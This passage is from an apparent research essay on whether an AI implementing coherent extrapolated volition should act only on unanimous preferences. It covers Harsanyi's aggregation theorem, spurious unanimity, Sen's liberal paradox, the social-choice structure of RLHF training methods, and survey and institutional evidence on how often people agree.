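In one coin flip, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Both flips give Ann a half chance of her apple and Bob a half chance of his strawberry, so Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the flips, and again the AI must be too. Half the value of apple-and-strawberry therefore equals half of 0.6*w* plus half of 0.5*v*, so the value of apple-and-strawberry is 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's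 utilities.

If we replace the apple and the strawberry with bananas, the same argument shows that *w* + *v* = 1. Unanimity also requires both weights to be positive, but it doesn't constrain them further. Suppose the AI can give Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, or give Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. The first is better if *w* is more than 5/11, and the second is better if *w* is less. To find *w*, the AI must judge how good it is to favour Ann over Bob, and Ann and Bob disagree about that.

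The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so one can choose units that absorb the weights and write the result as a plain sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this, but somebody still has to choose the units, and that choice sets the exchange rate the AI needed to compare ten strong wishes with sixty weak ones. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because Harsanyi's starts from a single profile and places no condition on how the weights would change if people's preferences were different.

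Expected utility theory also requires completeness, so an AI that meets Harsanyi's conditions must take a position on every dispute. It can't follow the Pareto rule in acting on points of agreement and leaving the rest unranked.

### Is the theorem a reason to add up utilities?

The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities because any alternative risks a choice that everyone opposes. It mainly argues against giving the AI a separate concern for equality. Suppose the AI can give Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, give Bob 1 and Ann 0, or give them 0.4 each. An AI that cares enough about equality prefers the last outcome to either of the others. If it follows expected utility theory, it must also prefer that outcome to a coin flip between the other two. But the coin flip has an expected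 utility of 0.5 for both Ann and Bob, so they both prefer it.

This is a real drawback, but a designer can avoid it by giving up a different assumption. A commenter on the post describes two agents. One wants 90 percent of the universe made into paperclips, and the other wants 90 percent made into staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off than that has to prefer a fair lottery between paperclips and staples to either outcome for certain. Expected utility theory forbids this, because a lottery can't be better than both of its prizes. Fairness, or the need to win people's cooperation, may therefore be a reason to reject the assumption that the AI ranks gambles by expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention other critics who accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but not when they are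 risky.

Sen raised a different objection. The utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles, and they may not measure how well off people are. He thought Harsanyi had proved "representation theorems" with little ethical import. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options, which adds up individual utilities. They prove that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must rank social states by a weighted variant of that sum. This gives the theorem utilitarian content, but only by assuming from the start that the utilities can be added, and the weights may still differ from person to person.

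The most useful extension for CEV may be to let the AI remain undecided. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) allows both people and society to leave some gambles unranked. The collective ranking then corresponds to a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. An AI could act only when every weighting in its set favours the same option.

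In the earlier example, the ten people who prefer P outweigh the sixty who prefer Q if a point on the ten's scale counts for more than 0.6 of a point on the sixty's. If the programmers consider every ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 reasonable, P wins under all of them and the AI can act. If they consider every ratio from 0.5 to 2 reasonable, P wins under some and Q under others, so there is no verdict. If they admit every possible weighting, they are back to the Pareto rule. The programmers can therefore choose how much to leave open, but they have to decide which weightings are reasonable, and choosing the narrower range means overriding sixty people in favour of ten.

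### Does training on human comparisons respect unanimity?

Developers already combine conflicting judgements when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify combining people's utilities in a weighted sum, but the standard method isn't designed to do that. The people comparing answers give their present opinions, not their extrapolated wishes, but one can still ask whether the result respects what they all agree on.

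The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) begins with an ideal case, in which the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer independently. Standard training then ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score, so standard training respects unanimity in this case.

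The Borda count doesn't always respect majorities. Suppose 60 people rank three answers PQR and 40 rank them QRP. A majority prefers P to each of the others, but Q wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers can end up using the Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

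Other training methods correspond to other voting rules. Some developers first replace the comparisons on each pair with the majority's choice, which in the ideal case leads to the Copeland rule: answers rank by how many majority contests they win. Nash learning from human feedback has no reward model. It trains the language model to produce answers that do well against any rival's in direct comparisons. If one answer beats every other by majority, the ideal version always gives that answer, and otherwise it gives a mixture, the same lottery that Brandl and Brandt recommend. Applied to the four futures in the running example, the ideal methods would give these results:

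| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard reward learning (Borda) | X, then Y, then Z, then W |
| Majority labels first (Copeland) | X, Y and Z tied, then W |
| Nash learning | X and Z two fifths of the time each, Y one fifth, W never |

All three put W last or avoid it altogether. But a real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it has to use the same parameters for all answers to be able to judge new ones. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can violate unanimity. In their setting, a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and training chooses the weights that best fit all the comparisons at once. For a broad class of training objectives, including the standard one, there are cases in which everybody prefers one answer and the reward model scores the other higher.

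Suppose, as an extreme example of how this can happen, that length is the only feature, and everyone likes a ten-line answer best, a one-line answer second and a two-line answer least. The reward model learns to favour length because that fits two of the three comparisons, both of which involve large differences in length. It then scores two lines above one line, although everyone in the data prefers one line. More features would fix this example, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show that the failure is possible but don't estimate how often it happens in deployed systems. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common, but they care about the failure because every standard voting rule avoids it.

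Even if a reward model respects unanimity, the trained language model can still favour an answer that everyone considers worse, because developers usually also penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original frequency of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the factor for the unanimously preferred answer is ten times as large as the factor for a worse one. If the original model gave the worse answer a hundred times as often, the trained model still gives it ten times as often.

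Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the standard method has poor social choice guarantees and that it is unclear what should replace it. They examine two procedures that are unanimous in a narrower sense, meaning that the AI does what is best by everyone's preferences if those preferences are identical. One holds a separate vote on each choice the AI will face, and the other follows the preferences of a person picked at random. Neither guarantees much when people differ. If the ten towns vote on the woods one by one, majorities vote to fell all ten, and everyone ends up worse off than before. A resident picked at random would keep their own town's wood and fell the other nine.

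## Can a unanimous verdict be mistaken?

Unanimous preferences never contradict one another, but people can all prefer the same option because some of them are wrong. Suppose two men have agreed to fight a duel, and either can still back out. On each man's scale, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel is worth 0, and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5. If a man thinks his chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) to him, which is positive only if *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. Each man puts his own chance at 85 percent. Fighting is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each, so both prefer it to no duel.

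In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use this example to argue that a society need not endorse every unanimous preference. The two men's estimates add up to 170 percent, so they can't both be right. If they agreed on the first man's chance of winning, at most one of them would want to fight, because the first man wants to fight only if that chance is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6.

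Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away the country's traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups may be rational, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge, because the observer can't accept both sets of reasons.

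Even a slight difference in beliefs can produce spurious agreement. Suppose Ann wants a valley left wild, Bob wants it farmed, and they will toss a coin unless they agree on another plan. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 52 percent, and Bob thinks it is 50 percent. Under a proposed plan, the valley stays wild if it rains and a fair draw from fifty tickets doesn't pick ticket one. Otherwise it is farmed. Ann puts the chance of a wild valley at 98 percent of 52 percent, or about 51 percent. Bob puts it at 49 percent, which leaves a 51 percent chance of a farm. Both prefer the plan to the coin toss. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, any two people whose probabilities differ, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases. An AI that searched for plans with unanimous support could find any number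 of such cases.

### Restricting the Pareto rule

Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the Pareto rule to fewer choices. They call a plan a lottery if everybody assigns the same probabilities to its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the collective preference to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is. The duel is not a lottery in this sense, so the condition doesn't require the collective preference to follow the men's shared wish to fight.

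Harsanyi's theorem assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin found that without this assumption, and with no restriction on the Pareto rule, a collective preference that fits expected utility theory must generally copy one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. Under the strong Pareto rule, no such preference exists. The restricted condition removes this impossibility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted condition holds exactly when the collective utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and the collective probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities. If the two men count equally, the duel's total utility is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so the collective preference is against it.

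Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, later proposed a test that keeps more unanimous verdicts. It respects a unanimous preference if a single belief could justify it for everybody, even if nobody holds that belief. The duel fails this test too, but the bridge could pass. Suppose losing the old way of life is worth 10 to those who dislike it and −10 to those who treasure it. If the old way of life survives, the bridge is worth nothing to the first group and 1 to the second. If everyone thought the chance of losing it was 5 percent, the bridge would be worth 0.5 to the first group and 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 to the second. An AI that used this test would build the bridge, although Mongin thinks the agreement carries no weight.

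### What shared knowledge would fix

Unlike an ordinary government, CEV works from what the duellists would want if they both knew what the AI knows. If they also accepted its estimate of who would win, at least one would back out.

Sharing knowledge also fixes mistakes that the restricted condition misses. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 in 100 are white. Two people each draw a white ball and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, so each is 90 percent sure that the number of white draws is odd. An observer who hears both estimates can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem complementary ignorance and raises it against the restricted condition. Because the two people agree on the probabilities, the condition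 requires society to adopt their mistaken estimate. An AI that extrapolated each person's wishes from their private knowledge alone would repeat the mistake, so it has to pool what people know before it counts their wishes.

But pooling evidence is not always enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities, and whose updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, must end up agreeing. People who start with different probabilities, called priors, can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose each duellist begins 99 percent sure that he will win, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the first man is going to win. The second man's odds fall from 99:1 to 99:4, so he is still 96 percent sure that he will win, and both still want to fight. He would back out only if the evidence favoured the first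 man by nearly twenty to one. An AI would have evidence that strong on many questions, but perhaps not on how an untried kind of society would turn out after a thousand years.

The AI could replace everybody's probabilities with its own. Mongin describes a similar approach among economists, who consult people only about outcomes and leave the probabilities to the observer. He finds one objection powerful, namely that no outcome is ever final. A country with a bridge is itself a gamble on everything that happens afterwards, and people may favour it because they disagree about what will happen. Alternatively, the AI could keep people's differing probabilities and ask for agreement about values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses such a condition, proposed by Danan and colleagues in 2016. It requires society to respect a unanimous preference when people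 have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men want opposite outcomes.

Mongin also describes an agreement that survives full knowledge. Everyone now knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, while the sentimentalists want the second and dislike the first. If each group values the effect it wants at 3 and the other at −1, the bridge is worth 2 to each, so both support it. Mongin still thinks the observer should not defer to them.

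His argument is weaker here. Nobody is mistaken, and each group accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more, as people do whenever they trade. The agreement also doesn't depend on a short list of options. Even if the AI could produce each effect separately, one group would prefer no change to either effect alone, so the bridge would still be the only change both groups support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice theory likewise suggests that the Pareto rule is more plausible without uncertainty. Spurious unanimity is therefore a good reason for an AI to check whether an agreement depends on conflicting beliefs, but not to reject every agreement between people with different motives.

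### The two readers

Sen (1970), in *The impossibility of a Paretian liberal*, raised a problem that does not depend on uncertainty. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two people, Lewd and Prude, either of whom might read it:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

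"Lewd reads it" and "Nobody reads it" differ only in whether Lewd reads it. If that is his own business, his preference decides, and "Lewd reads it" ranks above "Nobody reads it". By the same reasoning, Prude's preference ranks "Nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both of them would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto rule ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and the three rankings form a cycle.

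Sen's theorem generalises the example. If a procedure handles every profile, respects weak Pareto and gives at least two people the final say on one pair of options each, then some profile produces a cycle. The proof doesn't use independence, so the theorem also applies to procedures that violate it, such as the Borda count.

An AI that acts only on unanimous preferences avoids the cycle, but Prude loses his right. If Lewd is reading the book, both want the AI to give it to Prude instead. Once Prude has it, he would like to put it down, but Lewd objects, so there is no unanimous preference for letting him stop. Prude consented to reading the book only to keep it from Lewd.

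Some writers reply that these preferences are meddlesome, and that the conflict disappears if people care less about one another's private lives. Reflection might make people more tolerant, but nothing in CEV guarantees it. Others deny that Sen described liberalism. Hillinger and Lapham argued that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when the choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied, in a paper also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, that such a principle would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. He called it an "empty box" because it would add nothing to the Pareto rule.

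Lewd and Prude could also make a deal to give up their rights. This is a better reply if both actually sign, because they can decide for themselves whether the exchange is worth it. But an extrapolated wish is not a promise, and somebody would have to make sure Prude kept reading. Lewd's and Prude's reasons also conflict, much as in Mongin's cases. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an account in which Lewd wants to corrupt Prude, while Prude thinks it less dangerous to read the book himself than to let Lewd have it.

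Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) object that Sen's definition often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights. They describe rights using game forms, which specify what each person may do and what follows from everyone's actions. On this view, Prude has the right to put the book down and Lewd has the right to pick it up, however anyone ranks the results. If both use their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude did. The conflict with unanimity remains, but this version makes it easier to build an AI that respects rights, because the AI can leave certain actions to the people concerned and never look for unanimous improvements there. Sometimes this will leave everybody with a result they like less than another. Anyone who thinks Prude should be free to put the book down must accept that unanimity is not sufficient for action, and must use something other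 than unanimity to choose which matters to protect.

### Agreement that the procedure creates

Both of those arguments take the extrapolated wishes as given, but the programmers also decide how to extrapolate them, and that choice can determine whether the wishes agree. Arbital acknowledges that even a phrase like "know more" seems value-laden.

Suppose 99 people in 100 would want the AI to end ageing, and the other objects because she thinks a good life needs an end. If knowing more means knowing only the medical facts, she may still object. If it includes knowing how it feels to be healthy at 300, she may change her mind. So the count could be 99 to 1 or 100 to 0, depending on whether the programmers treat that experience as knowledge or as a way of giving her new values.

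Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" leaves even more room for choice. Suppose that 60 percent of eight billion people prefer future P and 40 percent prefer future Q. In each round of a simulated upbringing, everyone meets three people at random and adopts the view that most of them hold. P's share rises to 65 percent after one round, 72 percent after two and 80 percent after three. After nine rounds, we should expect nobody to prefer Q. If the programmers instead have people meet only those who already agree with them, the split stays at 60 to 40. Nobody learns anything about P or Q in either simulation. Real conversation also transmits facts and arguments, so an extrapolation would have to separate people who were persuaded by an argument from those who went along with the crowd.

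Arbital also describes a procedure that removes dissent openly. In its example, 90 percent of humanity, even on reflection, would accept a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes, and the extrapolated versions of the project's contributors would then approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate again, leaving out any part of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given unchecked power. If this left nothing of the 90 percent, a unanimous verdict would mean only that the other 10 percent agreed. Arbital argues that people who accept unilateral action have no grounds to complain when others unilaterally leave them out. Many readers will find the exclusion right in this case, but the justification for acting would then be the designers' moral judgement, not unanimity.

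One reply is that people can agree on a method before they know its results. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but could both accept an AI that works it out from general principles of evidence. Agreeing on the method first stops programmers from adjusting it to get a favourite answer, as long as they haven't looked at the answers. But if they never look, they can't find their errors. If they look and keep revising, Arbital warns, the version that passes will probably be the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. Agreement on a method may also be hard to get, since our objector to longer lives could reasonably reject a definition of knowledge that would change her mind.

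It would be safer to run several defensible versions of the extrapolation and act only on verdicts that appear in all of them. In the simulated upbringing, P would then win only if people also came to prefer it without pressure to conform. This would leave more questions undecided, and somebody would still have to decide which versions were defensible. A higher quota also offers some protection. If 60 people in 100 already support an option, a biased procedure must convert 16 more to reach a quota of 76, but all 40 others to reach unanimity. But designers who find that unanimity almost never occurs have more reason to look for a procedure that produces it.

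### Those who are not on the list

Even a perfect extrapolation reflects only the wishes of those it includes. Arbital includes all humans alive now, among them infants and uncontacted tribes, but not animals, the dead or people who don't exist yet. If everybody included wanted to own artificial people, the verdict would be unanimous and the artificial people would have no part in it. A majority can harm outsiders in the same way, and raising the quota to 100 percent doesn't help them unless somebody included objects on their behalf.

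According to Arbital, somebody would often object to a harmful practice. It argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so a small group that cared strongly should be able to prevent the harm. Under unanimity, one such person could block a new cruel practice. But if a cruel practice already existed and continued by default, one person who wanted to keep it could block its abolition.

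Adding more beings to the list also causes problems. Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, and that including them from the start could make a mistake permanent. If they are left out at first, extrapolated humans could still choose to protect them or include them later. Under the Pareto rule, the animals couldn't impose their preferences on anyone, but each would gain a veto, and the AI might never act. A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the present boundary isn't the obvious one either, because others might want equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, or weight for people in future generations. The designers can't use unanimity to decide who belongs on the list, because they need to know who is on it before they can tell whether everyone agrees.

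## How often do people agree unanimously or nearly so?

Suppose each person, after reflection, independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of dissenting from some verdict. Among 8 billion people we should expect eight dissenters, and the chance of having none is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent. For unanimity to be as likely as not, each person's chance of dissenting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

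A quota of 99.9 percent allows 8 million dissenters. Each person's chance of dissenting could then be almost a million times higher, just under one in a thousand, and the verdict would still almost certainly pass. In practice, most of the difficulty of reaching unanimity is in getting the last 0.1 percent of people to agree.

People share religions, teachers and temperaments, so real dissent isn't independent. This can make unanimity more likely. Suppose nobody dissents from 99 verdicts in 100, and a sect of 800 people dissents from the hundredth. The average is still eight dissenters per verdict, but 99 percent of verdicts are unanimous. So to work out how often unanimity occurs, we need to know how dissent clusters as well as its average level.

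Surveys can't detect dissent this rare. If 1,000 randomly chosen people all agree, the true share of dissenters could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level), which is 24 million people worldwide. Even if 70,000 people all agreed, there could still be about 340,000 dissenters. Surveys also exaggerate dissent, since some people misread the question or click at random. In a survey of Swiss residents for the language model *Apertus* (2025), about 12 percent of respondents failed a basic attention check. Surveys are therefore useful for testing whether agreement reaches two thirds or nine tenths, but not for distinguishing 99.9 percent agreement from unanimity.

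### Measured agreement

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 website visitors about sacrificing one life to save five. Visitors chose what a man should do when a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the Switch case, he can divert it to a track where it will kill one worker. In the Loop case, he can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it. In the Footbridge case, he can push a large man into its path.

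In all 42 countries, more people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. If each country had one vote on which sacrifice is most acceptable, the result would be unanimous. Individual people agreed far less. They were also not typical of the population, since about a third were young, college-educated men.

Agreement about AI is no higher. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries on whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. Of 40,960 respondents, 19,389 gave a favourable answer and 14,414 an unfavourable one. The other 7,157 have no recorded opinion, mostly because they had never heard of AI. Even if all of them came to think AI is good, the favourable share would be only 65 percent, which would not meet a two-thirds quota unless some of those who answered unfavourably changed their minds.

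The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, runs online discussions called Global Dialogues in more than 70 countries. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 percent of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. But Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, puts the figure at 37 percent for "government representatives". A change of wording or participants may therefore turn a majority into a minority. In the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps.

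These samples are diverse but not representative of the world's population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) lists about 1,000 participants in each round and finds that they match that population well by gender and fairly well by continent, but poorly by country, gender and age combined.

Questions that mention a trade-off also divide people. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports a poll in 34 countries on whether one's own country should cooperate on global challenges even if that means compromising on national interests. Support was 55 percent overall and 68 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa.

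The table compares seven of these results with quotas of 67, 75, 90 and 95 percent:

| Statement | Share who agree | Highest quota met |
|---|---|---|
| The man should act in Switch | 81% | 75% |
| The man should act in Loop | 72% | 67% |
| The man should act in Footbridge | 51% | none |
| AI is good for humanity | 57% of those with a view | none |
| AI could decide better than local elected representatives | 58% | none |
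| AI should not override established rules or authorities whenever it calculates a better outcome | at most 72% | at most 67% |
| My country should cooperate even at a cost to national interests | 55% | none |

The trolley figures are averages across countries. 28 percent agreed that AI should override rules, and some of the remaining 72 percent may have been undecided. At best, three of the seven statements reach 67 percent, one reaches 75 percent and none reaches 90 percent.

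Researchers choose questions that they expect to divide people, not ones that nearly everyone would answer the same way, such as whether to kill everyone. The table therefore understates how much people agree overall, but the choice of threshold matters only for questions that divide them.

### Principles and cases

People agree more easily on a principle than on what it requires. Awad and colleagues note that every culture prohibits some form of homicide, though cultures disagree about which killings are wrong. In both the Switch and Footbridge dilemmas, acting kills one person to save five, but support for acting is 30 percentage points lower in Footbridge.

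The Swiss survey asked about 11 principles for AI. *Apertus* reports high agreement and low disagreement with all of them, and in 71.8 percent of answers the respondent thought a chatbot should always or definitely follow the principle. One principle is to handle trade-offs between values openly. People on opposite sides of a trade-off can both accept this, because it doesn't specify which side should win.

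OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time and disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

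The published average of 80 percent agreement between the model and people is consistent with very different levels of agreement among the people themselves. Each ranking can be treated as a series of comparisons between two answers. If everybody sided with the model on the same four comparisons in five and against it on the fifth, people would agree unanimously on all five. If every comparison instead split people 80 to 20, two people chosen at random would agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and no comparison would meet a quota of 90 percent.

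In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons behind such rankings by having participants rate and write criteria for a good answer. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers describe some of these differences as irreconcilable. They also produced a short list for each prompt of at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Because the researchers removed the conflicts, someone who saw only the short lists might wrongly think the participants' wishes cohered.

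A crowd's average judgment can also be much easier to predict than its members' individual choices. Scores based on these criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of comparisons, but an individual's choice on only a little over 60 percent. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that developers who filter low-agreement examples out of their training data teach models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

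People disagree even about common sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) used ratings of 4,407 everyday statements by 2,046 people. Everyone who rated "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" thought that most others would agree with it, but only 89 percent agreed themselves. People tended to agree more on facts than on opinions, and more on plain descriptions than on abstract rules. About 23 people rated each statement, so a unanimous result would be weak evidence that the whole population agrees. If a tenth of the population rejected a statement, there would still be a 9 percent chance that all 23 raters agreed with it.

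CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes how Whiting and Watts used the same ratings to search for groups of people who all agreed on every statement in some set. Because each person had rated only 50 statements, they used a model to predict the missing answers. Most of the groups they found were small or agreed on only a few statements.

Acting on principles requires deciding particular cases, and a single plan may decide many. If 95 percent of people agree with each of ten decisions in a plan, and dissent on one is independent of dissent on the others, about 60 percent agree with all ten. If no one dissents on more than one decision, 50 percent agree with all ten.

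### Institutions that require unanimity

The usual warning against unanimity is the liberum veto in the old Polish parliament, the Sejm, which let any deputy end a session and void everything it had passed. The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third of those sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Most of the failures came late. No deputy broke up a session alone until 1652, but under Augustus III (1733–1763) only one session passed any laws. For decades deputies had pressed one another to give way, but magnates and foreign powers later realised that they needed to bribe only one deputy. The Sejm could escape the veto by forming a confederation, which decided by majority, and a confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791.

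Criminal juries reach unanimity much more often. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966) found that about 5.5 percent of American juries failed to reach a verdict. But Kalven and Zeisel also reconstructed the first ballot in 225 trials, and only 69 of those juries, or 31 percent, had begun unanimous. When the first ballot was split, the majority usually prevailed. Some of the jurors who changed their vote had presumably heard a good argument, while others may have given in because they were outnumbered and wanted to go home, but the verdict is the same either way.

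How often juries reach a verdict also depends on their size. If each juror independently had the same chance of holding out to the end, a 5.5 percent failure rate among juries of twelve would mean about one holdout in 210 people. At that rate, a jury of 1,000 would reach a verdict less than 1 percent of the time.

The Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, requires unanimity on matters such as taxation and foreign policy. For most other laws, it requires the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. The rate of deadlock is hard to calculate because governments rarely hold votes they expect to fail.

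Some of the EU's unanimous decisions involved bargaining. In December 2022, Hungary dropped its objections to a minimum corporate tax and a loan to Ukraine as part of a package that also reduced how much of Hungary's EU funding was frozen. A year later, when EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the others could decide without him.

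These records are an imperfect guide to extrapolated wishes. Institutions reach some agreements through pressure and trade, so an AI that counted only what each person wanted on reflection could find more dissent than the records show. But governments and deputies also block things they don't much mind, to win concessions for giving way. An AI would not face that kind of veto, because an extrapolated wish can't be a bluff.

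### Would reflection bring people together?

The simplest argument for convergence, from Yudkowsky, is that better information would resolve disagreements based on mistakes. If 30 percent of people oppose a plan and two thirds of them do so only because they are wrong about its effects, correcting them raises agreement from 70 to 90 percent. Another argument is that people should move towards the same answers if moral questions have right answers and reflection helps people find them.

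Shared human nature may also lead people to agree. Awad and colleagues think that basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms, best explain why the three trolley cases fall in the same order in every country. If people everywhere reason in much the same way, they may reach similar conclusions from the same facts. However, the shared pattern could be a bias that some people would reject on reflection and others would keep.

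Convergence would have to be extremely strong to produce unanimity. If the Switch figures held for the whole world, 19 percent of people, or 1.5 billion, would oppose diverting the trolley. Suppose reflection changed the minds of nine in ten of them and nobody else's. Agreement would rise to 98 percent, which meets every quota in the table, but about 150 million people would still dissent. The same tenfold reduction would have to happen nine more times before the expected number of dissenters fell below one.

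One argument for divergence is that people may agree now only because they haven't worked out what their principles imply. Suppose two people both believe that one should save as many lives as possible and never use a person merely as a means. They agree until they think about Footbridge, where they can't follow both principles. If one then gives up the first principle and the other gives up the second, reflection has made each of them more consistent but has also made them disagree.

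Changes in moral opinion don't always lead to more agreement. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of the sacrifice in Footbridge-type cases has risen steadily over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. As a minority view becomes more popular, opinion first moves towards an even split, and it may or may not later settle on the other side.

Professional philosophers have thought about these cases for longer than almost anyone. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 63 percent favoured diverting the trolley in the Switch case, 13 percent opposed it, and the rest gave other answers. This is some evidence that reflection doesn't easily lead to agreement. But philosophers have limited time and a professional interest in finding new positions, so the survey doesn't show what much longer reflection would do.

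Social pressure could hide how much people agree or disagree. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save five in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If so, an extrapolation that removed this pressure might make countries more alike, but it might also reveal disagreements within a country that people now keep to themselves.

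### What deliberation experiments can show

Deliberative Polls, which give people information and have them discuss an issue, have tended to bring participants closer on what the dispute is about without generally increasing agreement on the best option. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the gap between the liberal and conservative groups widened. Deliberation can therefore raise or lower agreement depending on who talks to whom.

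The level of agreement also depends on who is asked. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) concerns Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who had already chosen to work for peace. Agreement among them would be encouraging, but it would not show that Israelis and Palestinians in general would agree.

A better experiment could separate the causes of agreement. One group would receive only information, a second would also discuss it, and a third would learn only what other people think. If opinions moved as much in the third group as in the second, conformity would be a likely explanation. Researchers could repeat the questions a year later to see which changes last. The experiment would not show what people would want after decades of growing up together, or with abilities that nobody has yet, and with a few thousand participants it could not detect the last 8 million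 dissenters.

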